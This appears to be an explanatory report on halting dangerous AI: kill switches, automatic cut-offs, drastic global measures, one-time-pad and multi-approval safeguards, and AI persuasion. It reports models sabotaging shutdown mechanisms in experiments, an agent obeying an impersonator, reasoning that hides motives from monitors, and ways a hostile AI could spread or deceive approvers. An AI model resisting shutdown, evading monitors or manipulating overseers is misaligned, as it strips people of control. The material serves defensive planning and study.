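Anthropic has focused more on detecting sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically, according to Axios. The company has shown that it can withdraw a model quickly. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 in June. But withdrawing a product from customers is easier than stopping an agent that is trying to keep running.

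Companies that use agents made by others need their own controls. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, has developed Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or everything in a company's account, and then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. This range is useful because staff are more likely to stop one agent than the whole business. Many companies may not be ready to use such a tool well. In a Deloitte survey cited by RAND, only one in five firms already adopting AI said it had a "mature model for governance of autonomous agents".

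Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from different companies independently coded about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases that Perez kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it, people mostly lacked clear authority in cases of deepfakes and fraud, and mostly lacked the technical means in cases involving robots, vehicles and agents. Reported incidents are not a representative sample, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about AI use in general. The finding about agents is still worrying because somebody has to build the technical means in advance, whereas a new law can supply authority.

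Perez also found that none of the frontier developers' safety frameworks provides for halting a running model. OpenAI's 30-minute rule partly addresses this, and the company plans to revise its framework to bring its new safeguards together.

Nobody knows how these tools would perform against a capable AI trying to defeat them, and this is their largest weakness. MuleSoft says its stop order holds even if an agent tries to evade it, but Axios notes that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed for evasion. Laboratory results give some reason for doubt. In more than 100,000 trials of 13 models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the researchers put the command to allow shutdown in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a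 user's messages.

Those models date from 2025, and the experiments made resistance easy to provoke. In other, more realistic scenarios, which Perez also cites, resistance appeared in about 16% of cases and was one of the least common kinds of misbehaviour. The experiments suggest that a shutdown instruction is not a reliable safeguard, but they are weaker evidence of how often real systems would resist.

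An agent can also obey the wrong person. Perez describes one that deleted its files, handed over its administrator privileges and shut itself down because a stranger had changed their display name to match its owner's. Agents therefore need a secure way to check who sent a stop command, or attackers could use the command to switch off the agents that defend a network.

### Automatic cut-offs and false trips

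People can be slow to stop even an obvious danger. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts railway station, and passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Perez uses the case to show that a clearly marked button which anyone may press can still go unused. OpenAI's staff had a harder judgement to make in June, when they let the agents' test continue after an alert. An automatic cut-off would have stopped both the escalator and the test without waiting for someone to decide, but it would also act on alarms that a person would have dismissed.

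Whether that is worth it depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, D the damage an AI could do while a person decides, and C the cost of a false trip. If the person would eventually reach the right decision, an automatic cut-off does better when:

pD > (1 − p)C

Suppose one alarm in 70 is real, as in the earlier example of a monitor with a second check. An automatic response is then worthwhile only if waiting would allow at least 69 times as much damage as a false alarm would cost. If pausing a research run wastes $10,000, the delay would have to allow more than $690,000 of damage, which agents breaking into another company could easily do. If shutting down a large part of a cloud service costs $100 million, the delay would have to allow $6.9 billion of damage, nearly five times the threshold that Stix and colleagues use for loss of control. These figures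 support automating the cheapest measures first and leaving people in charge of nearly everything in Class 1, at least until alarms become far more reliable.

A faster attack raises D, so some Class 1 measures might have to become automatic too against an AI that could spread within minutes. A temporary hold is a sensible compromise, in which software could delay an agent's next action or limit its connections while a person investigates. This would be much less disruptive than a full stop. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged about 95% of agents' violations an average of 3.7 steps before they happened, so an early hold might often be enough.

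The trigger also has to measure something the AI cannot easily disguise. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning models write down, but Fortune (2026) reports research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. A breaker that also tracks network traffic and credential use would be harder to evade.

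Gruetzemacher wants every circuit breaker to fail safe, meaning that a damaged breaker disconnects the AI. That is the right default for a research cluster, but it is more dangerous where people depend on the AI, because an attacker could disrupt a hospital just by damaging the breaker. Perez makes a related point about chemical plants, where trained operators shut equipment down in sequence because an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Similarly, the breaker for an AI that manages a hospital's drug supply should cut the connection only after handing the work to simpler software or to staff who have practised doing it by hand.

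## Last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

If a hostile AI had copied itself to computers in many countries, no developer or government could reach every machine running it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls a shutdown relatively straightforward if the AI runs only in data centres, and considers copies on consumer hardware a more pessimistic case. Axios points out that no red button for AI exists, although President Trump has said that people will "always have something to stop them".

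In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three drastic measures: nuclear explosions in space that would disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI programs that would fight the hostile AI. He concluded that none is likely to work reliably.

### Measures one country could take quickly

Vermeer chose these three because each could conceivably have worldwide effects and the United States might be able to carry it out alone and at short notice. He had in mind an emergency in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and officials have determined that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the survival of the US government. The AI may also be able to keep running without human maintainers.

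Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. He also set aside physical strikes and high-powered microwave weapons, which seemed too hard to use on a global scale. Recent events support his view of strikes. Drones hit Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, but the outages were temporary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). A campaign against every building that might hold a copy of the AI would have to be far larger.

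### How an electromagnetic pulse damages electronics

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can disable electronics over a wide area. Hartnett (2024), in *The Karzas-Latter-Seiler Model of a High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse*, explains how the fastest part arises. Gamma rays from the explosion travel down into the atmosphere and knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them emit a powerful pulse. These fast electrons also free many slower ones, which make the air conduct electricity and partly counteract the pulse. Beyond a certain bomb size, the field on the ground therefore levels off at about 50,000 volts per metre.

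*EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) divides the pulse into three parts. E1, the part just described, rises within a few billionths of a second and can damage electronics. E2 resembles a nearby lightning strike. E3, which is slower and resembles a severe solar storm, can make the voltage on a power grid collapse and may damage transformers. Vermeer considers using E1 against the AI's computers and treats E3 mainly as a source of collateral damage.

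E1 does most of its harm by creating a voltage in wires. At full strength it would produce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, which could permanently damage small components. Longer wires pick up more energy, so equipment attached to long cables is the most vulnerable.

Buildings weaken the field before it reaches the equipment inside. Engineers measure this shielding in decibels (dB), and a shield of *d* decibels reduces the field to 10^(−*d*/20) of its outside strength. The National Coordinating Center for Communications gives rules of thumb for how much common buildings shield in its *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines* (2019). The table applies these rules to a field of 50,000 volts per metre.

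| Building | Shielding | Field inside (volts per metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0 dB | 50,000 |
| Masonry | 5 dB | about 28,000 |
| Concrete, no windows | 10 dB | about 16,000 |
| Metal siding, no windows | 20 dB | 5,000 |
| All metal, no windows | 30 dB | about 1,600 |

According to the same US government guidelines, the voltages inside a building with 10 to 20 dB of shielding are unlikely to cause problems for equipment. Vermeer expects the materials and design of large computing facilities to protect them especially well. Small handheld devices are also relatively immune unless they have a long antenna or a power cord attached. A pulse might therefore spare many of the data centres and phones that held copies of the AI, while sending its full surge through power lines, which can stretch for hundreds of kilometres. It could still harm a data centre through its electricity supply, because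 a surge on the grid may destroy the electronics of a backup generator wired to start automatically.

The strong part of the pulse also covers less ground than people often imagine. A single explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would receive less than half the peak field. Vermeer estimates that the field would exceed 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

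15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

Covering all of it would take 1,500 detonations. They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them, and nobody knows how long. An AI that survived the early ones might use the delay to move or prepare.

### Four assumptions that must all hold

Vermeer argues that a pulse would be a viable defence only if four things were true:

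1. A pulse at peak strength would damage or disrupt enough of the important electronics on the ground.
2. The United States would have enough suitable warheads, and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack would harm the AI's ability to achieve its goals more than it harmed people's ability to survive and respond.
4. Other nuclear powers would not launch a massive counterattack.

Researchers have little evidence on how much damage to expect. In a 1962 test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.45-megaton bomb above the Pacific, and the pulse knocked out street lights and telephone service in Hawaii, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*. The American Physical Society reports that the test also damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit, and describes the test's recordings as some of the only data from a real high-altitude nuclear test. In 1963, the United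 States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop above-ground testing.

Laboratory tests only partly make up for this. Das, Guttromson and Catanach (2024), in *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis*, explain that testing is so expensive that engineers often judge a whole class of grid equipment from one or a few samples. The three researchers are helping to build a simulation of the US grid because the grid's vulnerability is "not well known".

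Experts also disagree about what the existing evidence shows. After three years of research, EPRI (2019), a research institute for the electricity industry, concluded that a pulse could cause a regional power cut but not a nationwide grid failure. It expected recovery to take about as long as after other large power cuts, provided utilities first added protection against E1. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that policymakers who relied on EPRI's methods and conclusions would leave the grid without effective protection. More than 60 utilities, which would have to pay for much of that protection, helped fund EPRI's study. The study covered only the transmission system, and Horton acknowledges in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that a real pulse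 "would hit everything".

Neither view makes the pulse attractive as a weapon against AI. If EPRI is right, an AI that depended on the grid might lose power for only as long as after a big storm. If the task force is right, the AI might lose power for much longer, but so would hospitals and water pumps. CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse* warns that damage could spread from one kind of infrastructure to others and affect millions of homes and businesses.

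The supply of warheads is a problem mainly for a worldwide attack. Vermeer assumes that the United States has or could obtain enough for a short list of targets, such as all the data centres in one country. But if officials knew where the AI was running, cutting the power there would do less harm than a pulse, so they would have less need for one.

The assumptions about damage and harm to people also conflict. A more destructive pulse is more likely to stop the AI, but it also deprives people of more of the computers, telephones and electricity they need to respond. If the AI survived in shielded robots or restored itself from backups, people would have badly damaged their own defence. If the four assumptions were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 24%. The conflict probably makes the real chance lower.

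Other countries could retaliate before anyone learned whether the pulse had worked. Vermeer warns that the attack would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war, because the United States would be using nuclear weapons to cripple other countries' infrastructure. Damage to satellites could increase the danger if it interfered with the systems that other governments use to detect an attack or communicate. Convincing those governments in time that this was not a nuclear war would require joint preparation, which rules out a quick decision by one state. The plan also depends on people still controlling their military command systems, a condition that Vox lists but Vermeer does not.

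### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself further and its existing copies from working together. Engineers designed the internet to keep operating when parts of it fail, and Vermeer finds few, if any, central points where one government could turn it off. He considers three ways to shut it down.

The first is the system that directs traffic between the roughly 200,000 separately managed networks that make up the internet. These networks tell each other which addresses they can reach, and an error in this system caused a massive Facebook outage in 2021. To disrupt the whole internet this way, the US government would have to control nearly all of the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Other operators would notice, and their equipment might automatically reverse the change. A capable AI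 might also find its own routes through smaller networks.

Shutting down the domain name system, which translates names such as that of a hospital's website into numerical addresses, would deprive people of a service designed for them but might barely affect the AI, which could use the numerical addresses directly. The system looks easier to control because twelve organisations operate its main directory, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But nearly 2,000 copies of the directory's servers operate around the world, and other computers store recent answers, so most names would probably keep working for about a day.

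Officials could instead disconnect the internet's physical links. Undersea cables carry almost all internet traffic between continents, but more than 600 are active or planned, and the world has more than 1,500 exchange points where networks connect. A complete disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous agreement between governments. Even then, private lines and satellite links would remain. Suspected cable sabotage has disrupted service on islands near Taiwan and in the Arctic, but traffic between major countries can take many more routes.

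Shutting down the internet would do enormous harm to society, because banks, traffic control, emergency services, armed forces and the control systems of power and water companies all use it. A shutdown would contain the AI but not remove it, and responders would have to organise the removal without the internet.

Vermeer agrees to some extent with Gruetzemacher that a partial shutdown could still disrupt an AI, since cutting the busiest routes could seriously slow its spread. How much this would help depends on how much data the AI needs to send. Over a 10-megabit-per-second satellite link, one terabyte of model weights would take more than nine days to transfer, while a short instruction from one copy to another would take about a second. A partial shutdown would therefore hinder copying far more than coordination. It would help most before the AI had established itself in many countries,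 and much less in the emergency that Vermeer imagines.

### Using AI against AI

Vermeer thinks AI tools have a better chance of working than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, though nobody has built them. Digital vermin, an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the hostile AI. Hunter/killer AI would find the hostile AI on infected machines and delete it.

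The hunter would have an important advantage in computing power. It could use whole data centres that governments had reserved for it, while the hostile AI might have to rely on scattered machines whose owners were trying to keep it out. That might compensate for some restrictions on what the hunter could do. But the hunter would still have to break into unfamiliar systems and defeat an opponent that adapts, and Vermeer doubts that people could give it enough independence to win and still keep control of it. Vox reports that the AI researcher Nate Soares, who broadly agrees with Vermeer's conclusions, is even more sceptical of using AI to keep AI in check.

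The attack on Hugging Face gives a practical reason for this worry. A hunter would need hacking skills and freedom similar to those of OpenAI's agents, and its makers would probably have less time to test it.

Digital vermin could be even harder to control. They would have to modify themselves to keep up with the hostile AI, and Vermeer treats a built-in off switch as optional because the AI might find it and use it to shut them down. Without a switch, people could defeat the AI and be left with computers full of programs that nobody could remove. Vox compares the idea to the cane toads brought to Australia in the 1930s to eat beetles. The toads did little to the beetles, killed many other species and are still causing damage. Vox sees an advantage in AI tools because they would not require destroying infrastructure, but hospital staff may find a computer busy with pointless calculations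 as useless as a broken one.

Gruetzemacher would use these tools later in the response because they cannot immediately cut off the computers and networks that an AI depends on. He considers them more useful for removing an AI that responders have already contained. This change is sensible because a contained AI has fewer ways to escape or fight back, and the hunter might need less freedom to defeat it.

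Another government might also mistake a hunter program for an attack. An American program that broke into Chinese computers and deleted software would look much like an ordinary cyberattack, even if the software was hostile AI. A safer version would run only on networks whose owners had agreed to allow it. It would miss copies of the AI elsewhere, but it would not need to hack in, and the owners could test it beforehand.

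Vermeer suggests combining the three measures. Governments might release AI tools first, then restrict the internet to limit the hostile AI's movements, and keep the pulse for an existential threat that survived both. Each measure could cover weaknesses in the others, but they could also interfere with one another. Restricting the internet might cut the AI tools off from the people supervising them, and a pulse could disable the data centres running the tools.

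### Whether a response is hopeless

Vermeer told Vox that "we have only bad options left to us" against a malevolent AI that has spread worldwide. He concludes that existing technical tools may offer no effective answer to such an AI, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is imperative.

His analysis supports that pessimism for a country acting alone and without preparation. It doesn't show that every response would fail, because he deliberately left out local measures and anything that needs lengthy coordination during the crisis. He says earlier planning could make rapid local, regional and national responses possible.

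Preparation could remove several of the obstacles Vermeer identifies. He considers physical disconnection infeasible partly because today's internet lacks exchange points that staff can disconnect quickly, but engineers could build them. Network companies in different countries could agree in advance on who may order a disconnection. Governments could also arrange ways to explain an emergency measure to other states before they mistake it for an attack.

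Other obstacles would remain even with excellent planning. Concrete and metal would still shield computers from an electromagnetic pulse, an AI could still do without domain names, and nobody knows how to make a hunter AI that is both powerful enough and reliably obedient. Planning therefore helps most with network restrictions, somewhat with AI tools and least with the pulse. Vermeer did not test how well a coordinated response would work, so his paper gives a good reason to prepare one but little evidence that it would succeed.

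The prospects for defence also depend on how severe Vermeer's scenario is. An AI that can maintain itself could wait out a long shutdown, but one that still needs people to repair servers and run power stations would gradually lose machines. A slow, coordinated search might succeed against an AI that depends on people, even where a single worldwide attack would fail. Vermeer considers an extinction-level catastrophe improbable but thinks less extreme losses of control are likely enough to justify preparation.

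Even a successful shutdown might not undo the AI's effects, because other people and systems may have already acted on its output, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out. For example, if a hostile AI had placed false orders for medicines, responders would still have to correct them after the shutdown.

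## Building defences that a more intelligent attacker cannot easily break

Vermeer found that emergency measures against an AI that had already spread would probably fail. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), he and Chad Heitzenrater propose that some safeguards built beforehand could work even against a superintelligence, because they rest on limits that greater intelligence does not remove. They present this as a hypothesis and do not claim that a perfect defence is possible. Their aim is to make attacks slow, expensive and likely to be noticed.

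### Limits that intelligence does not remove

The limits come from computation, information and physics.

Some calculations take more steps than any computer could perform. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values, and a machine that tried 10^30 of them every second would need more than 10^39 years to try them all. This rules out finding the key by trial and error, though an attacker might still find a shortcut.

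Information theory gives a stricter limit. An attacker who has seen nothing that depends on a secret random number cannot work out the number by thinking harder.

Physical limits restrict what an AI can reach and predict. It cannot send data down a cable that staff have unplugged. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that in chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow until the outcome is unpredictable, and that no amount of intelligence removes all of them. Defenders can exploit this by making some decisions at random. Suppose inspectors use a physical source of randomness to select commands to check, so that each command has a one in ten chance of being checked. An attacker that needs 20 false commands to pass unchecked has about a 12% chance of succeeding, however well it understands the inspectors.

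Vermeer and Heitzenrater turn such limits into defences with four concepts from security engineering. Take an order to disconnect a power station from the network:

- **Primitives** are the basic building blocks, such as a random key or a calculation that is hard to reverse.
- **Protocols** are the rules for combining them. One might require the station to check a code before it obeys the order.
- **Practices** keep the protocol usable by real people, who might store the keys in a safe and change them every month.
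- **A threat model** describes exactly what the attacker can do. It might be able to read every message but not enter the building.

The threat model matters most because a safeguard is secure only against a particular set of abilities. Gruetzemacher warns against designing infrastructure protection for human attackers and assuming it will also stop an AI.

Gruetzemacher builds on the hypothesis by trying to close off attacks that are certain to work, leaving a hostile AI with only uncertain ones. He suggests building a check into robots' hardware so that they stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment that people control. Two people would have to be physically present to restart a large power station after a manual shutdown. Experts would then list every other condition necessary for people to regain control. He admits that his examples need much more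 technical detail and that it is unclear which organisation could manage the work.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. Each time AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add another layer of defence.

At first AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, so Alice and Bob move them offline. They put their equipment inside a Faraday cage, a conductive enclosure that blocks radio signals. They also switch to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. By the end, AIvan may be able to invent new physics, and Alice and Bob fall back on a one-time pad, a truly random secret key that they use once and destroy.

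Each layer makes AIvan use more time, energy or computing power, and gives people another chance to notice the attack. But the layers are less independent than they appear in the story. The one-time pad makes the earlier encryption unnecessary, but it doesn't replace the offline storage or the shielding, because AIvan can still read the message if it gets the pad.

### What the one-time pad proves

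Suppose Alice wants to send the order STOP. She numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds a random key letter to each letter of the message. If a total is above 25, she subtracts 26.

| | First letter | Second letter | Third letter | Fourth letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | S (18) | T (19) | O (14) | P (15) |
| Random key | H (7) | C (2) | U (20) | L (11) |
| Encrypted message | Z (25) | V (21) | I (8) | A (0) |

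Bob has the same key and subtracts it from ZVIA to recover STOP. AIvan sees only ZVIA. It could try all 456,976 four-letter keys, but that would not help:

| If the key was | The message was |
|---|---|
| HCUL | STOP |
| LGEN | OPEN |
| DVAH | WAIT |

Every four-letter message fits exactly one key, and every key was equally likely. Let M be the message, K the key and C the encrypted message. By Bayes' rule:

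P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m) × P(K = c − m) ÷ P(C = c) = P(M = m)

The last step works because P(K = c − m) and P(C = c) both equal 1/456,976. If AIvan gave STOP a 70% chance and OPEN a 30% chance before intercepting ZVIA, it should give them the same chances afterwards. A faster computer or a new theorem would not help, because ZVIA contains no evidence about which message Alice chose. AIvan does learn the message's length and when she sent it.

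Ordinary encryption uses a short key to protect a long message. Usually only one key turns the encrypted text back into sensible language, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key and recognise the right one.

### What the proof leaves open

A one-time pad needs a key as long as all the messages it will protect combined, so nobody uses one for ordinary internet traffic. Emergency orders are short enough that key length isn't a problem. A power company that received a 1,000-byte order every hour would use less than nine megabytes of key a year. Someone would have to deliver the key by hand and guard it, because AIvan could read all the orders if it obtained a copy.

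The proof also assumes that Alice uses each key only once. If she encrypts two messages with the same key, AIvan can subtract one encrypted message from the other. This cancels the key and leaves the difference between the original messages, which may be enough to work out both. The key must be truly random too. If a faulty device can produce only four billion different keys, AIvan can test them all, and very few will decrypt a long message into readable text.

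Secrecy does not stop tampering. If AIvan guesses that Alice has sent STOP, it can change ZVIA to VRYY on the way without needing the key, and Bob will decrypt it as OPEN.

Alice can prevent this with a second code whose security also doesn't depend on AIvan's computing power. She and Bob share two more random numbers, *a* and *b*, for each message. Alice converts the message to a number *m* and attaches the remainder when *am* + *b* is divided by a large prime number *p*. AIvan cannot tell which value of *a* they used, so a changed message has a 1 in *p* chance of passing Bob's check. With a 20-digit prime, that is less than 1 in 10^19.

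Even a properly used one-time pad can fail because of the machine that implements it. The post *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* notes that one-time pads failed unexpectedly during the Second World War. In 1943, for example, engineers at Bell Labs noticed that an American machine using one-time keys gave off electrical signals that revealed the original text. The mathematics was sound, but it didn't account for those signals.

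Finally, AIvan can ask Bob what the message was, perhaps while pretending to be Alice.

### Codes that rest on hard problems

Most of the internet relies on encryption that lets strangers communicate without first meeting to exchange a pad. In RSA, one of the best-known systems, each user publishes the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone can use that number to encrypt a message to the user or check the user's signature, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt or sign. Nobody has proved that finding the primes must be hard. RSA is secure only because no known method is fast enough, and a more intelligent attacker might find a faster one.

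In September 2026, people broke the record for factoring RSA numbers twice in 16 days with help from AI. The record had been 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, and then *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gave the two factors of an 896-bit number, which Weis had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis used idle graphics chips.

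These records came from running a known method faster. For a number N, the work this method needs grows roughly as:

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) applies this formula to Weis's result, which took about 30 chip-years. The last column below is calculated as if the work divided perfectly among 100,000 such chips.

| Key length | Work compared with 896 bits | Chip-years | Time on 100,000 chips |
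|---|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 | under 3 hours |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 900 | about 3 days |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion | 1 trillion | 10 million years |

The estimates are rough because they ignore memory limits and other practical obstacles. They still show that a large company could break old 1,024-bit keys, while today's standard 2,048-bit keys are safe from this method even if AI makes the software a thousand times faster.

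Better methods of attack are the greater danger, and AI has started to find them. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that agents working with cryptographers found ways to forge 1,024-bit signatures and factor keys of that length using fewer resources than before. Neither method threatens longer keys.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The US post-quantum standards are unaffected, and the companies joined the government in calling for a faster move to those standards.

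Those standards also rest on unproved assumptions. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, the regular grids of points behind several of the standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reviewed the attack in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG found that the attack would need vastly more computation than earlier ones, which are already far beyond practical reach. But the attack means that lengthening the keys adds much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed, and CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon.

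These results support the order in which Alice and Bob add their layers. Post-quantum encryption is a good defence for everyday traffic, but defenders should be ready to replace it. CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that operators can quickly replace a broken scheme. For the few messages that must stay secret or authentic in the worst case, such as an order to shut down a power station, the one-time methods are worth the inconvenience.

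### How far AI can persuade people

Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a side channel, a way around a security protocol. They argue that persuasion is never certain to work and that an attempt may expose the attacker. The best recent evidence shows that AI is better at persuasion than human experts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral subject.

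| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's view | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

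The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Defenders could therefore limit how much a confined AI may write to its guards. This would be only a partial defence, because the AI would still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

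Changing an opinion about policy is also very different from getting an engineer to break a safety rule. The participants had nothing to lose by agreeing, and nobody had warned them that the other side might be hostile. Even so, 52% of those who initially opposed the AI's position did not end up supporting it, which fits the claim that persuasion is uncertain. But some of the models in the study are already old, and a hostile AI could choose the most easily persuaded employee and lie about an emergency.

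### Requiring several approvals

If an AI is not certain to persuade one person, it should find persuading several harder. Suppose it has a probability *q* of deceiving any one approver, and an action needs *n* approvals. If the approvers judge independently, the AI succeeds with probability *q*^*n*. If *q* is 20%, a figure invented for illustration, requiring three approvers instead of one cuts the AI's chance of success to 0.8%.

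Real approvers are rarely independent. They may read the same forged report or trust the same colleague. Let *s* be the chance that one shared deception fools all of them. The AI then succeeds with probability:

P = s + (1 − s)q^n

The attacker can also try again, and its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* separate attempts is 1 − (1 − P)^k. The table uses *s* = 5%.

| Approvals needed | One attempt, independent approvers | One attempt, with shared deception | Ten attempts, with shared deception |
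|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% | 94% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 40% |

Increasing the number of approvers from three to five helps very little here, because a forgery that fools everyone will also fool the two new ones. Defenders would gain more by having the approvers check in different ways. One could check the server records and another could telephone the hospital on a number found independently, with neither hearing the other's opinion first. The post *Some ideas on how to handle mildly superpersuasive* assumes that a person persuaded by an AI could not persuade the next person in the same way, except perhaps when the message is something people feel compelled to share. People would feel compelled to share a false report that patients are dying, so the exception may apply here.

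Catching failed attempts helps even more. If each failure has a probability *d* of leading somebody to report the AI and cut it off, its chance of ever succeeding is:

P ÷ (P + (1 − P)d)

With three approvers, shared deception and a 50% chance of a report, this comes to about 11%, even if the AI can keep trying indefinitely until someone reports it. Staff therefore need an easy way to report strange requests, and they should not be punished if a request turns out to be genuine.

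Software can enforce the approvals by splitting a key among the approvers. To split the number 7, for example, a computer could give one person a random number, say 19, and the other 14. Their sum is 33, and subtracting 26 gives 7. Neither person can learn anything about the 7 from their share alone, for the same reason that nobody can learn anything from ZVIA without the pad.

Requiring many approvals also slows down people with good reasons to act. If each of five people has a 95% chance of answering the phone, all five will answer only 77% of the time. Letting any three of the five approve almost removes this problem, but it gives an AI more people to try. If the AI has an independent 20% chance of deceiving each approver, its chance of getting three approvals is 0.8% when three specific people must approve and 5.8% when any three of five can. For dangerous equipment, it is usually sensible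 to make stopping easy and require two people to restart, as in Gruetzemacher's power-station example. Where stopping is also dangerous, as with a hospital's ventilators, both stopping and restarting need protection.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Few systems have been proven secure. Most security depends on finding and fixing flaws in ordinary software before an attacker uses them, and AI speeds up both attackers and defenders.

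In July 2025 about 50 experts met in Washington to discuss the balance between attack and defence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that participants broadly agreed AI had changed cyberattacks only gradually, since criminals were making plenty of money with older methods. Several expected AI to help defenders find and repair flaws, but also to make impersonation and other attacks that exploit human trust more effective. One thought defenders would fix flaws faster and on a larger scale than attackers could match.

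The attack on Hugging Face has made part of this assessment out of date, because in 2025 the experts knew of AI systems evading safeguards only in controlled experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues' results support the experts' worry about human trust.

Defenders get a head start when they can search for flaws using models that attackers don't have, as Anthropic and OpenAI did before they reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the government.

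After finding a flaw, defenders still have to write a fix and install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to disrupt hospitals across England that had not protected their computers. AI can write a fix in minutes, but a hospital may still need weeks to check that the fix does not break a scanner.

Defenders' head start protects people only if it is longer than the time needed for repairs. Suppose defenders find a flaw and take 60 days to install the fix everywhere. Attackers who discover the flaw after 90 days are too late, but if a new open-weight model lets them find it after 30 days, they have 30 days to use it. Publishing a fix can shorten the head start further, because attackers can compare the old and new software to see what changed.

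Replacing cryptography takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027, starting with the most critical, and call this schedule aggressive. According to *Is RSA broken?*, NIST's general timetable allows RSA until the end of 2035. The American government has since called for a faster change, but many smaller organisations will lack the engineers and the early knowledge of the problem that Anthropic and OpenAI have.

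AI therefore probably favours defenders where one company can find a flaw and update every copy of its software, as a cloud provider can, and attackers where thousands of separate owners must each install the fix, as with hospital equipment and water pumps. The experts in Washington blamed the slow adoption of defensive AI more on organisational problems than on technical limits. Organisations struggled with too many alerts, legal requirements and the cost of fitting new tools into old systems. Governments could help defenders by paying for fixes, helping to install them and providing early access to strong models.

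### The case that defence cannot work

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this approach as protection against superintelligence. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, and that governments must stop its development.

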